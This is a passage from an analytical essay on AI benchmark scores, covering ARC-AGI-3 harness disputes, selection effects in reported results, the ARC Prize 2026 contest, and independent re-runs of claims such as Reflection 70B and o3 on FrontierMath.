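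The 5.5-point gap between Sol's public and hidden scores could still be chance. If a model's scores on single games have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between averages over 25 and 55 games has a standard error of about 6 points. It is therefore uncertain which set of games is harder, and whether Sol or Opus 5 ranks higher. If Sol's hidden score with OpenAI's settings were the same fraction of its public score as before, it would be about 22%, well below Opus 5's score. If the gap stayed at 5.5 points, it would be about 33%, slightly above Opus 5's. To settle the ranking, someone would have had to run Sol with OpenAI's settings on the hidden games, or compare both models on the public ones.

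According to The Decoder, there was also a dispute over whether the foundation had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the official scores of 7.8% and 30.2% didn't come from equal conditions either, even though the foundation used the same prompt for every model.

### Chollet's rule and a second harness

Chollet replied that he ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings if a company had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and made them available to all its customers. Retained reasoning and compaction met both conditions. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but accepted this "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". He also said that the foundation and OpenAI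 had already discussed at length how best to test OpenAI's models, especially with compaction.

The rule is sensible and fairly easy to apply to a feature that existed before the benchmark, but it will be harder to apply to later features. A company that knows how much memory matters in ARC-AGI-3 could improve its memory features with these games in mind and then sell those features to everyone. Outsiders would have no way to tell whether the company had developed them for the benchmark.

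In September the foundation began reporting two results for ARC-AGI-3, one with each of two harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal and the same for every provider, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising long histories. Neither gives the model tools, such as the ability to run code.

### Twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra

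OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September, was the first model with published scores under both harnesses. ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
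| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

These results support OpenAI's July explanation much better than its own experiment did, because the foundation ran the tests itself on hidden games. At every level of effort, the model did far better and cost less when it could keep its reasoning. On the games it solved both ways, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took little more than a quarter of the time.

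The bottom two rows show that, oddly, Astra scored twice as high on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but the reason may be that the harness deletes private reasoning and keeps visible replies. With private reasoning switched off, a model has to do any thinking in its visible reply, where it is kept. At low effort, it does some of that thinking privately and loses it. If this is right, the Standard score depends partly on whether a model reasons privately or in its visible reply.

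Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter harness. Scores from low to high effort differ by at most 1.9 points, about the value of one game in 55, so the 99.9% is best read as the luckiest of several nearly equal runs. A fair comparison, with both runs at maximum effort, is 62.7% against 98.6%. The choice of run also affected OpenAI's publicity. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the draft sent to journalists before the launch gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published post gave 99.99%. The draft figure matches the maximum-effort run. The published figure is slightly higher than any score in the foundation's records, where the 99.9% is listed more exactly as 99.95%.

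TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. These scores come from different harnesses. Putting the published results in a grid makes the available comparisons clearer:

| | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% semi-private, 13.3% public | 38.3% public |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% semi-private | 99.9% semi-private |

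In the left column, the newer model scored eight times as much as the older one on the same hidden games with the same harness. The right column is less exact because it mixes game sets and compares a self-reported score with a verified one, but the improvement there is also large. TNW's headline is therefore an overstatement. Sol scored nowhere near 99.9% even when its reasoning was kept, so the harness can't have produced Astra's score by itself, though it did let a better model use what it had worked out.

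### The $10,000 limit

All twelve runs cost more than the testing policy's limit of $10,000. In September, ARC Prize still displayed a note on the leaderboard saying that it shows only systems below that amount. Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332. At list prices, the twelve runs cost about $358,500 in total.

The foundation gives no reason for the exception in the policy or in its post about Astra. OpenAI may have provided free use of the model. The policy permits this, and the foundation always calculates costs from list prices, so it could have spent far less than the costs in the table. In that case, the limit would not have been needed to protect a small nonprofit's budget. But this is a guess, and the policy has no exception for donated computing.

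The limit could affect scores as well as the foundation's finances, because the foundation had planned since June to enforce it with a maximum cost for each game. Dividing $10,000 equally among 55 games gives $182 per game, but Astra's run at maximum effort with the Standard harness cost an average of $475 per game. If the foundation stopped other models at a lower amount, they could have lost points on games they would have solved with a higher limit. Publishing the limit used in each test would remove this doubt.

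### One column, two harnesses

The foundation promised in September to label the harness beside every ARC-AGI-3 result. Its summary table of results, however, gives one score per model and no harness. ARC Prize lists these, among others:

| Model | Release (2026) | ARC-AGI-3 score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.95% | Provider Adapter |
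| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 72.44% | Not stated |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 97.46% | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% | Not stated |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.09% | Not stated |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 100.00% | Not stated |

The first two models' scores match the ones the foundation published separately, so it is clear which harness produced them. The column therefore mixes scores from both harnesses, and reading down it to compare models repeats the mistake of the reports that compared 7.8% with 99.9%.

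Among the newest models, the order by listed score is GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon. The table doesn't show whether this order would be the same with the Standard harness. It could easily change, because the four scores span only 2.5 points, less than the value of one and a half games, while switching harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort. The table also doesn't label the harness used for Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose 72.44% is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score if both used the Standard harness but 27 points lower if both used the Provider Adapter harness.

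### A harness that worked on one game

Chollet's rule still excluded harnesses that developers had built for the games. The foundation had presented its main evidence against such harnesses in March, in the technical report for the launch. It had tested a Duke University harness with Claude Opus 4.6 on two games. On a version of tr87, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without it. The Decoder took this to mean that custom-built strategies don't transfer to new games, and that the real obstacle was neither screen reading nor the interface format.

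The example supports the second point better than the first. A model that can score 97.1% through a text interface can evidently read the screen well enough, at least in that game. But the two games differ in difficulty as well as in how familiar they were to the harness's developers. Only two of the 14 people who tried bp35 finished it, making it one of the hardest public games for humans, while the foundation later described tr87 as a game on which most models make some progress. The 0% score on bp35 could mean that the strategies didn't transfer, or that the game was too difficult for this model with any amount of help. Testing the harness on several hidden games of ordinary difficulty would have distinguished between the two explanations.

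### Schema's 99%

By summer, specially designed harnesses were doing well on all the public games. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reported 58.1% with GPT-5.5. Its agent wrote a Python program that imitated the game and used it to plan, though its performance varied between runs. With the foundation's own harness, GPT-5.5 had a verified score of 0.43% on the hidden games.

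Schema, the best-known of these harnesses, takes the same idea further. It doesn't contain the rules of any game. Zeng and colleagues describe four operations, which the model can use in any order:

1. The model writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current one and an action.
2. The harness runs the program on every move so far and reports each wrong prediction, which the model then tries to correct.
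3. The harness searches for a winning series of moves inside the program, without touching the real game.
4. The harness plays the plan one move at a time. If the game does something that the program didn't predict, it drops the rest of the plan and returns control to the model.

On the third level of ls20, for instance, an early version of the program predicted that the carried key would stay orange, but it turned blue. The harness reported one wrong prediction out of 139. After the model added the missing colour rule, a search found a plan of 15 moves by examining about 2,500 simulated moves. Only moves in the real game count towards RHAE, so the search did not lower the system's score.

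In a later experiment on ten of the longest games, Zeng and colleagues removed one part of Schema at a time. With Claude Opus 4.8, the complete harness scored 72.9%. The score fell to 52.4% when the harness no longer stopped at a wrong prediction, and to 58.8% when the model described the rules in ordinary sentences instead of a program. The agent that ran out of energy in ls20 after returning to an empty refuelling station was playing without the stopping rule. Its first move contradicted its assumption, but the harness still carried out the other 42 moves of the plan.

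Schema's original announcement, which westurner quoted on the forum Hacker News, reported 99% on the public set with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each score combined two sets of runs. The team first ran every game with the cheaper option, Opus 4.8 or Sol at extra-high effort. It then used the stronger option, Fable 5 or Sol at maximum effort, to re-run every game that had scored below 80, and kept the better score for each.

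### The better of two runs

Keeping the better of two scores raises the average even if the system hasn't improved. Suppose an agent scores 100% on a game half the time and 0 otherwise. Its true average is 50%. With two tries, it scores 0 on both a quarter of the time, so the average of its better scores is 75%.

There is a general formula for scores that follow a normal distribution. The better of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. If both runs have the same true average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and are independent, the distance between them is on average 2*σ*/√π. Adding half of that gives:

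expected better score = *μ* + *σ*/√π ≈ *μ* + 0.56*σ*

Choosing the better of two results raises a benchmark score more if the tester chooses separately for each game than if the tester chooses between whole runs. If the score on each of 25 games has a standard deviation of 20 points between runs, the average over all the games has a standard deviation of only 20/√25 = 4 points, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. Choosing the better of two complete runs then adds about 2.3 points to the average. Choosing the better score for each game adds about 11.3 points, because the tester discards the lower score on every game before bad luck on some games can cancel good luck on others.

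Schema's rule adds less than this because it left games with a score of 80 or more alone. It also brought in a stronger model for the second run, so most of the improvement may have been real. The paper that Zeng and colleagues published in September makes it possible to check, since it gives separate scores for all four configurations on every game. In those results, Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on six games and Sol at extra-high effort on three. Applying the old rule to the new scores gives:

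| Models | First option alone | Stronger option alone | Combined by the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, then Fable 5 | 86.1% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| Sol at extra-high, then maximum effort | 91.8% | 96.7% | 95.7% |

The stronger option alone beats the combination in both cases. The selection therefore can't be the main reason for Schema's 99%, and the rule looks more like a way to save money than to inflate the score. The combined score was still a poor way to report the result, because readers could not tell from it what either model had achieved or how much of it came from second attempts.

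### What the public games can't show

The choice of games is a bigger problem for Schema than selection among runs. Its developers could watch the system fail on any of the 25 public games, change the harness and try again, which can lead to overfitting even if nobody writes down a solution. The foundation warns about this in general, and *ARC-AGI-3* does not treat public scores as a valid measure of progress. Schema has no score on the hidden games, which the foundation doesn't give to researchers.

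Contamination is a less likely explanation. According to Zeng and colleagues, the training data of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ended in January or February 2026, before the public games came out in March. Only the few preview games were available earlier.

There is also some evidence that Schema works outside ARC-AGI-3. Zeng and colleagues tested it with GPT-6 Astra on 21 public games from DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium effort, it won an average of 19.3 games over three runs, compared with 8.7 for a basic harness. At maximum effort, the gap was smaller, at 20.3 games to 18.0. A harness that only contained tricks for ARC-AGI-3 would not have helped with these text games. Schema's score is therefore unlikely to collapse completely on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, though it could still drop by many points.

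Other systems besides Schema also scored near the top of the public set. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 completed all 183 levels, for a score of 100%. An official scorecard confirms the result, but it only records how the agent played the public games, and the foundation does not count that as a verified score. In the same project, Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the games. This is a good result for passing knowledge between models, but it is weak evidence of how Gemini learns an unfamiliar game, because the manuals already contained much of what it would otherwise have had to discover by exploring.

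Other developers used products they had not designed for the benchmark. Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, scored a reported 99.95% with a loop that stored the game's history in a file and let the model look up what it needed. NVIDIA used a general-purpose agent called AVO and deliberately left out a component for modelling ARC games, but borrowed parts of the interface from VISTA, a harness made for such games. TNW reports that NVIDIA's system completed every level with Claude Opus 5.

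Chollet's distinction between general settings and custom harnesses is hard to apply to these cases. A file of past moves is useful for almost any long task, but someone still had to connect it to the games, and could adjust the connection until it worked. Zeng and colleagues ran the public games in Claude Code and Codex, ordinary coding software that lets a model write notes and run programs but wasn't built to solve ARC-AGI-3. They got scores between 45% and 62%, compared with 1% to 20% in the foundation's basic harness. The foundation excludes both products from its normal tests because they provide tools, and it has a reasonable argument, since the people who set the human baseline had no computer to run simulations on.

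### Which score describes the model?

The foundation defends the Standard harness by saying that it gives every model the same information and lets the model choose what to remember. It argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The notes are also visible in the replays, so anyone can read the conclusions the model wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness relies on reasoning that stays hidden on the company's side, so the foundation can see that a score went up but can't inspect what the model carried forward.

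OpenAI argues that customers never use its models with their reasoning deleted after every step, so a test under those conditions doesn't measure the product they use. Its advice to rely only on tests with its recommended settings would also favour OpenAI, but that doesn't make the advice wrong. Testing every model in the same harness can still put some at a disadvantage. A harness that keeps visible notes and deletes private reasoning favours models that write more of their reasoning in their visible output, and companies train their models differently in this respect.

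The comparison with people is a stronger reason to prefer the Provider Adapter score. The foundation's policy says that it tries to give humans and AI systems exactly the same testing procedure, and the people tested in the San Francisco test centre could remember their reasoning between key presses. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to measure how efficiently a system learns a new game compared with a person, so a model that remembers its own conclusions is the more natural counterpart. The extra memory also contains no knowledge of the games beyond what the model learned by playing, as long as the company's hidden software does only what the company says.

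The Standard score is still useful for comparing models over time and for measuring how well a model records what it has learned. A model that scores 98.6% in one harness and 62.7% in the other can learn nearly all of the games, but often doesn't write down enough to continue once it loses its memory of them. AI agents need this skill when a task outlasts their memory, as do people who hand unfinished work to a colleague.

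## Autumn 2026: models reach the top of all three versions

When GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, top scores on the two older versions of the benchmark were also nearing the maximum. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, and ARC Prize lists its scores as 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 achieved the ARC-AGI-3 score with the Provider Adapter harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 70.3% with the Standard harness, behind Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%.

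### From four tasks to 115

In spring 2025 the best models solved three or four of the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 solved about 115. In late 2025 and early 2026, systems that outsiders had built around a commercial model were at or near the top. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes one that produces many candidate answers and then judges between them. On 3 February it had the highest verified score, 18.7 points above the next system that Land lists, and cost about two and a half times as much as that system.

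| Date | System | Verified ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | about $30 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | not listed |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | not listed |
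| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | not listed |

In March 2026 The Decoder called the first two versions "effectively saturated" and gave most of the credit to such surrounding software. That was a fair description of the winter, but by July a commercial model without any outside software was almost 20 points ahead of Land's system. Elaborate harnesses seem to have made the high scores possible a few months earlier.

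The leading models are now too close together to rank. GPT-6.2 and GPT-5.6 are only four tasks apart.

ARC-AGI-1 has probably reached its ceiling. Ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score exactly 98.5% on it, and no model in ARC Prize's table scores higher. On 100 tasks, that means missing one and a half, with the half presumably coming from a task with two test grids. If the errors were random, some models would miss none and others three or four. The identical scores suggest that the models all fail on the same grids, perhaps because the examples allow more than one rule or because the official answer is wrong.

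### The last ARC-AGI-2 competition

The foundation announced the results of ARC Prize 2026 on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, the target since 2024, and shared a $150,000 bonus. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes the Grand Prize as the first that ARC-AGI has awarded. (The top score would have won it in any case, because ARC Prize had decided to award the prize in the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest.)

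A score of 91.25% is 109.5 tasks out of 120, with partial credit for tasks that have several test grids. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 95%, so a system that solves 85% of such tasks on average would rarely score this high. Luck can't easily explain why four teams scored above 85%, though the top score among thousands of entrants tends to be a lucky one.

Tufa Labs, a Zurich company, came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Fields Model came second on ARC-AGI-3. Nobody won that contest's $700,000 Grand Prize.

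The two contests drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries. The ARC-AGI-2 contest of 2025 had 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, according to Chollet and colleagues. The number of papers submitted for a separate prize rose from 90 to 708. (Faisal dates the 90 papers to 2024, but that was the 2025 figure.)

### What fits into twelve hours

Contest entries can't call a commercial model, so they need one that fits on the contest's machine. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) works out what this allows. An entry gets four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors, each with 24 gigabytes of memory, for at most 12 hours. In that time it has to attempt the 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks together, which is about 340 test grids. Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B produces about 490 tokens per second on this hardware:

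490 × 43,200 seconds ≈ 21 million tokens, or about 62,000 per test grid

That is enough for one long attempt at each grid, but not two. The o3 preview of December 2024 used about 56,000 tokens per sample, and took 6 or 1,024 samples for each of the easier ARC-AGI-1 tasks. An entry built on this Qwen model can therefore use about as many tokens on a harder puzzle as the o3 preview used for one sample.

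The limit also keeps the cost down. Chollet and colleagues put the best entry of 2025 at $0.20 per task. If the foundation prices machine time as it did then, Yi-Chia Chen's run cost about the same per task. That is roughly a two-hundredth of the cost per task of Land's system in February, which scored 18 points lower. The two ran on different hidden sets of matched difficulty. Neither figure includes the cost of training the models.

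Faisal describes the methods behind the year's results only in general terms, as symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. Test-time adaptation includes techniques such as the test-time training that MindsAI and the ARChitects used in 2024. Good open models evidently weren't enough without further work, since Qwen3.8-27B has a verified score of 42.4% on the semi-private tasks, less than half the winning score.

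According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs' ARC-AGI-3 entry in June used a small open model that writes and runs Python programs. One member of the team, Dries Smit, had won the 2025 preview contest with a nearly random search. In the notes to an interview with the team, Scarfe says this approach collapsed once the foundation began to score efficiency. At least in Smit's case, the new scoring made brute force a losing strategy, as the foundation wanted.

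Tufa's 72.56% also counts against the view that custom harnesses only learn the public games. Schema and similar systems had scored close to 100% on those games, but nobody knew how well they would do on hidden ones. Tufa's system was also built for these games and used a far weaker model than Schema's, yet it did well on games its developers had never seen. This result doesn't verify Schema's score.

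One of the smaller entries, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the semi-private tasks, which were used for the leaderboard that entrants saw during the contest. The model is almost three times the size of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which scored 2% in 2025, but has less than a three-hundredth of the parameters of Qwen3.8-27B.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program that uses no neural networks. AlexNot searches for the short program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. It builds new candidates from the better ones, guided by hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks for $0.000035 each. Icecuber, a 2020 search program, solved 1.6% of the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Better-guided search can evidently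 get further, though AlexNot's score is for public tasks, which Case and Danger could study. Combined with NVARC, the winning system of 2025, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

### What an offline score rules out

The public tasks can enter a model's training data in many ways. The semi-private tasks can enter it only through the servers of the companies whose models the foundation tests. There is no known way for the private tasks to enter it, because the program is run where the tasks are held, without an internet connection, and the open model inside it finished its original training before being given them. A leak would have to come from the foundation or from Kaggle.

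The contest rules guard against two other ways to get a misleading score. Teams could tune their systems to the semi-private scores they saw during the contest, but their ranking depended on the private set. ARC Prize also requires participants to publish their code before they receive an official private score, so outsiders can look for tricks and rerun the system on public tasks. By contrast, outsiders have neither GPT-6.2's weights nor the hidden tasks.

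The result also makes the commercial scores more believable. A much smaller offline system scored 91.25% on tasks that never left the foundation's control, about 1.4 standard errors below GPT-6.2's 95.8% on the semi-private tasks. The semi-private tasks may still have leaked over a year and a half of testing, but since December a leak has no longer been needed to explain why a leading model would solve nearly all of these puzzles.

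An offline score says nothing about practice with similar puzzles, which contest teams and the makers of open models can produce in any number.

### Half as many actions as people

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to make such practice less useful and to measure how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar game. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on that measure, but GPT-6 Astra overtook them. ARC Prize reports that at maximum effort, with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The score hardly reflects this because the credit for each level is capped, so a model that needed half as many actions as Astra could not score noticeably higher.

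ARC Prize now thinks its expectation holds only for brute-force methods, because leading models tend either to fail at a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. Its table of ARC-AGI-3 scores fits this fairly well. Of the 19 models with a score, six are above 95%, ten are at about 10% or below, and three are in between. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But some of the divide may come from the harness, which the table doesn't list.

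The 96% is a strong result for the quantity that the foundation chose to measure. It is less certain that Astra learns a game more efficiently than a person, because the two had different reasons to save actions. People had limited time, earned $5 for each game they finished, and were not told to use few moves, so it made sense for them to try things out rather than stop to think. A model can think for any length of time between moves without losing points. Testing a second group of people, told that only the number of actions counted, would show how much of Astra's lead comes from this difference. They would probably use fewer actions, though perhaps not half as many.

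People still play the games for far less money than models do. The foundation paid its participants about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. The Astra run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or $315 per game, which is about 25 times as much. ARC Prize also calculates the cost of powering a person's brain. At 20 watts and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, a 90-minute session uses $0.006 of electricity, or about $0.0007 for each of nine games. That figure would be better compared with the servers' electricity bill than with the $315, a retail price that also covers hardware, staff and profit.

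### Notes in a shorthand of its own

The notes Astra wrote with the Standard harness show part of what it had worked out. ARC Prize found that the model invented a compact notation for each game. Other models had done something similar, but Astra's notes were more precise and contained more information.

The public game s5i5 has coloured mechanisms that change length. Astra referred to each one by the number of its colour and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists three changes in order. A line like "9−=(39,4)" recorded that the control that shortens mechanism 9 was at (39,4). In another game, wa30, Astra noted the turn and the player's position, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. ARC Prize calls this algebraic shorthand but does not call it a programming language.

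In the foundation's replays from May, earlier models often noticed useful facts but didn't turn them into a plan. Astra's notes contain the state of the game, the rules and the next steps in a form the model can use directly on the following turn. But the notes weren't complete enough to replace its private reasoning. Without that reasoning, Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize published only selected examples, so it isn't clear how often the notes were wrong.

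When ARC Prize let Astra run code, in a separate harness called PRO-LONG, the model wrote small software libraries for individual games. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize keeps these runs separate from its comparison with people.

### Right answers and intended rules

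The best evidence on whether models find the rule the designer intended still comes from Beger and colleagues. They tested models of o3's generation on simple ConceptARC puzzles and found that correct answers could rest on coincidences in the digits. This finding may not apply to models that solve 95% of ARC-AGI-2, where several rules interact and a coincidence that fits every example should be harder to find. But ARC-AGI-2 scores are still based only on the final grids, so they can't rule out the same problem. Repeating the experiment with the 2026 models would cost little, and the public tasks would be enough.

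The games give better evidence because later levels build on the rules of earlier ones, so a false rule usually leads to extra actions or ends the game. Opus 4.7, for example, got past the first level of ka59 with a false idea of the game's rules, but the second level exposed the mistake. A model that completes nearly every level with half the usual number of actions must have most of the rules right, at least as far as they affect play. It might still represent them very differently from a person, and the games can't test whether it could use them anywhere else.

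### A target that moves

ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3 came close to solving it. GPT-5.6 passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 less than 16 months after its launch, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted from 25 March to 2 September 2026. Each time, the foundation said the result was not artificial general intelligence and prepared a harder test. To a critic, the foundation seems to move the target whenever a machine reaches it, so that no result could ever count as success.

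The foundation responds that it never meant the series to be a final test of general intelligence. In its launch post for ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) said that it focuses on the gap between what is easy for people and what is hard for AI, and that general intelligence arrives when nobody can find any more tasks in that gap. On this view, each version measures the part of the gap that is visible at the time, and solving it is a reason to look for the next part. The foundation also points out that it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, before models reached the top, that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

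This is a good defence of the later versions. It works less well for the first, because Chollet claimed in 2019 that a program with human-level results on it could learn a wide range of other tasks. The definition also has a weakness, since failing to find a task in the gap proves little unless people have searched hard, and someone can always propose another. How long the search takes is more informative. The foundation needed years to build ARC-AGI-2, which lasted about one or two commercial product cycles. If models keep solving new tests faster than people can design them, the gap is closing in practice, whether or not anyone can show that it is zero.

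The design of the tests may also help explain why they lasted such a short time. All three versions have tasks with fixed rules and a definite solution, and a model can check its ideas against examples or a game's responses. ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as tightly bounded, with deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike most of what people do. These properties make the scores reliable and easy to compare. They also make it easy to produce practice problems and automatically reward a model for solving them, and training works best on tasks of this kind.

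### The plan for ARC-AGI-4

The foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says it will target what the organisers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. In September ARC Prize said it was studying how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.

It is already debatable whether such a gap exists. The organisers accept that AI can work through open problems once someone has formalised them, and they cite a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Mathematicians had sought a proof for more than 160 years, so this one presumably contains some ideas that nobody had written down. If producing those ideas doesn't count as invention, the distinction must depend on who finds and formulates the problem.

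Invention also fits awkwardly with the foundation's definition of the gap. Every earlier version used tasks that ordinary people could solve without training, but most people rarely invent anything by the standards of a research laboratory. If ARC-AGI-4 asks for inventions that only a few experts could produce, a low AI score won't show that AI differs from people in general. The foundation could avoid this by asking for small everyday inventions, such as a new children's game or a way to carry too many bags, but then someone has to decide which answers are new and which are good. Two honest judges could mark the same answer differently, a source of disagreement that the first three versions didn't have.

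## 2024 to 2026: re-runs of other benchmarks

The ARC Prize Foundation routinely tests other people's systems on hidden tasks, but most benchmarks have no organisation that does this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. The known disputes come from the small remainder, and testers are more likely to check a score that looks surprising, so a list of famous failures probably makes reported scores look less reliable than they are.

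### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". Davison reports in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* that Shumer said it beat GPT-4o on every benchmark tested. The model was supposedly built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with extra training to check its own reasoning before answering.

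Two days later the testing company Artificial Analysis published a re-run of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B’s performance questioned, accused of fraud* reports that the model scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and significantly lower than Llama 3.1 70B. The extra training seemed to have made the model worse on this test.

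Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong. The Decoder (2024) reports that he said the public files mixed several models and the version on his own servers did better. He gave Artificial Analysis access to a privately hosted model, but the company still couldn't reproduce his results, according to Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false*. Five days after the announcement, Shumer apologised and said he had got ahead of himself.

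Sahil Chaudhary, who had provided the training data, later published a post-mortem. When it came out, Shumer still could not reproduce the world record he had announced and was trying to validate the scores himself, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report*. Outsiders could download the weights, as they could with Qwen3 on ARC-AGI, so they found the problem in only two days.

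### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. On 18 April 2025, two days after o3 was released, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). As with ARC-AGI, the released o3 was not the model OpenAI had announced.

The problem set had also changed. According to the version history on systems-analysis.ru, OpenAI's figure came from 180 problems, and the set had grown to 300 by the end of February. At 25%, the December model would have solved 45 of the 180. If it had solved none of the 120 new problems, it would have scored 15% on the full set. Harder new problems can therefore explain at most 10 of the 15 points, and most of the rest must come from the model or its configuration.

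Results for o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, show how much the configuration may matter. OpenAI reported that it solved over 32% of the problems when prompted to use a Python tool. Epoch AI got 11% with its own harness, according to the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. The post adds that OpenAI's score was almost as high on the hardest problems (28%) as overall, whereas Epoch AI found that o3-mini, at medium effort, did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. A better harness might help most on hard problems, but nobody seems to have tested this by running both harnesses on the same set of problems.

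Some readers suspected another cause, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the group acknowledged that it had not explained this relationship clearly enough. OpenAI has all 290 non-public problems in the three original tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. It also has 28 of the 48 problems in a harder fourth tier, with their solutions. Epoch AI keeps the rest to itself, which allows a check similar to ARC-AGI's comparison of public and hidden tasks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro:

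| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The two differences point in opposite directions, and Epoch AI found neither statistically significant. They are not evidence that OpenAI's access raised the model's score, although Tier 4's 20 held-back problems are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

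LMArena ranks chatbots using ratings calculated from visitors' votes. A visitor asks two unnamed models the same question and picks the better answer. A model rated *d* points above another should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

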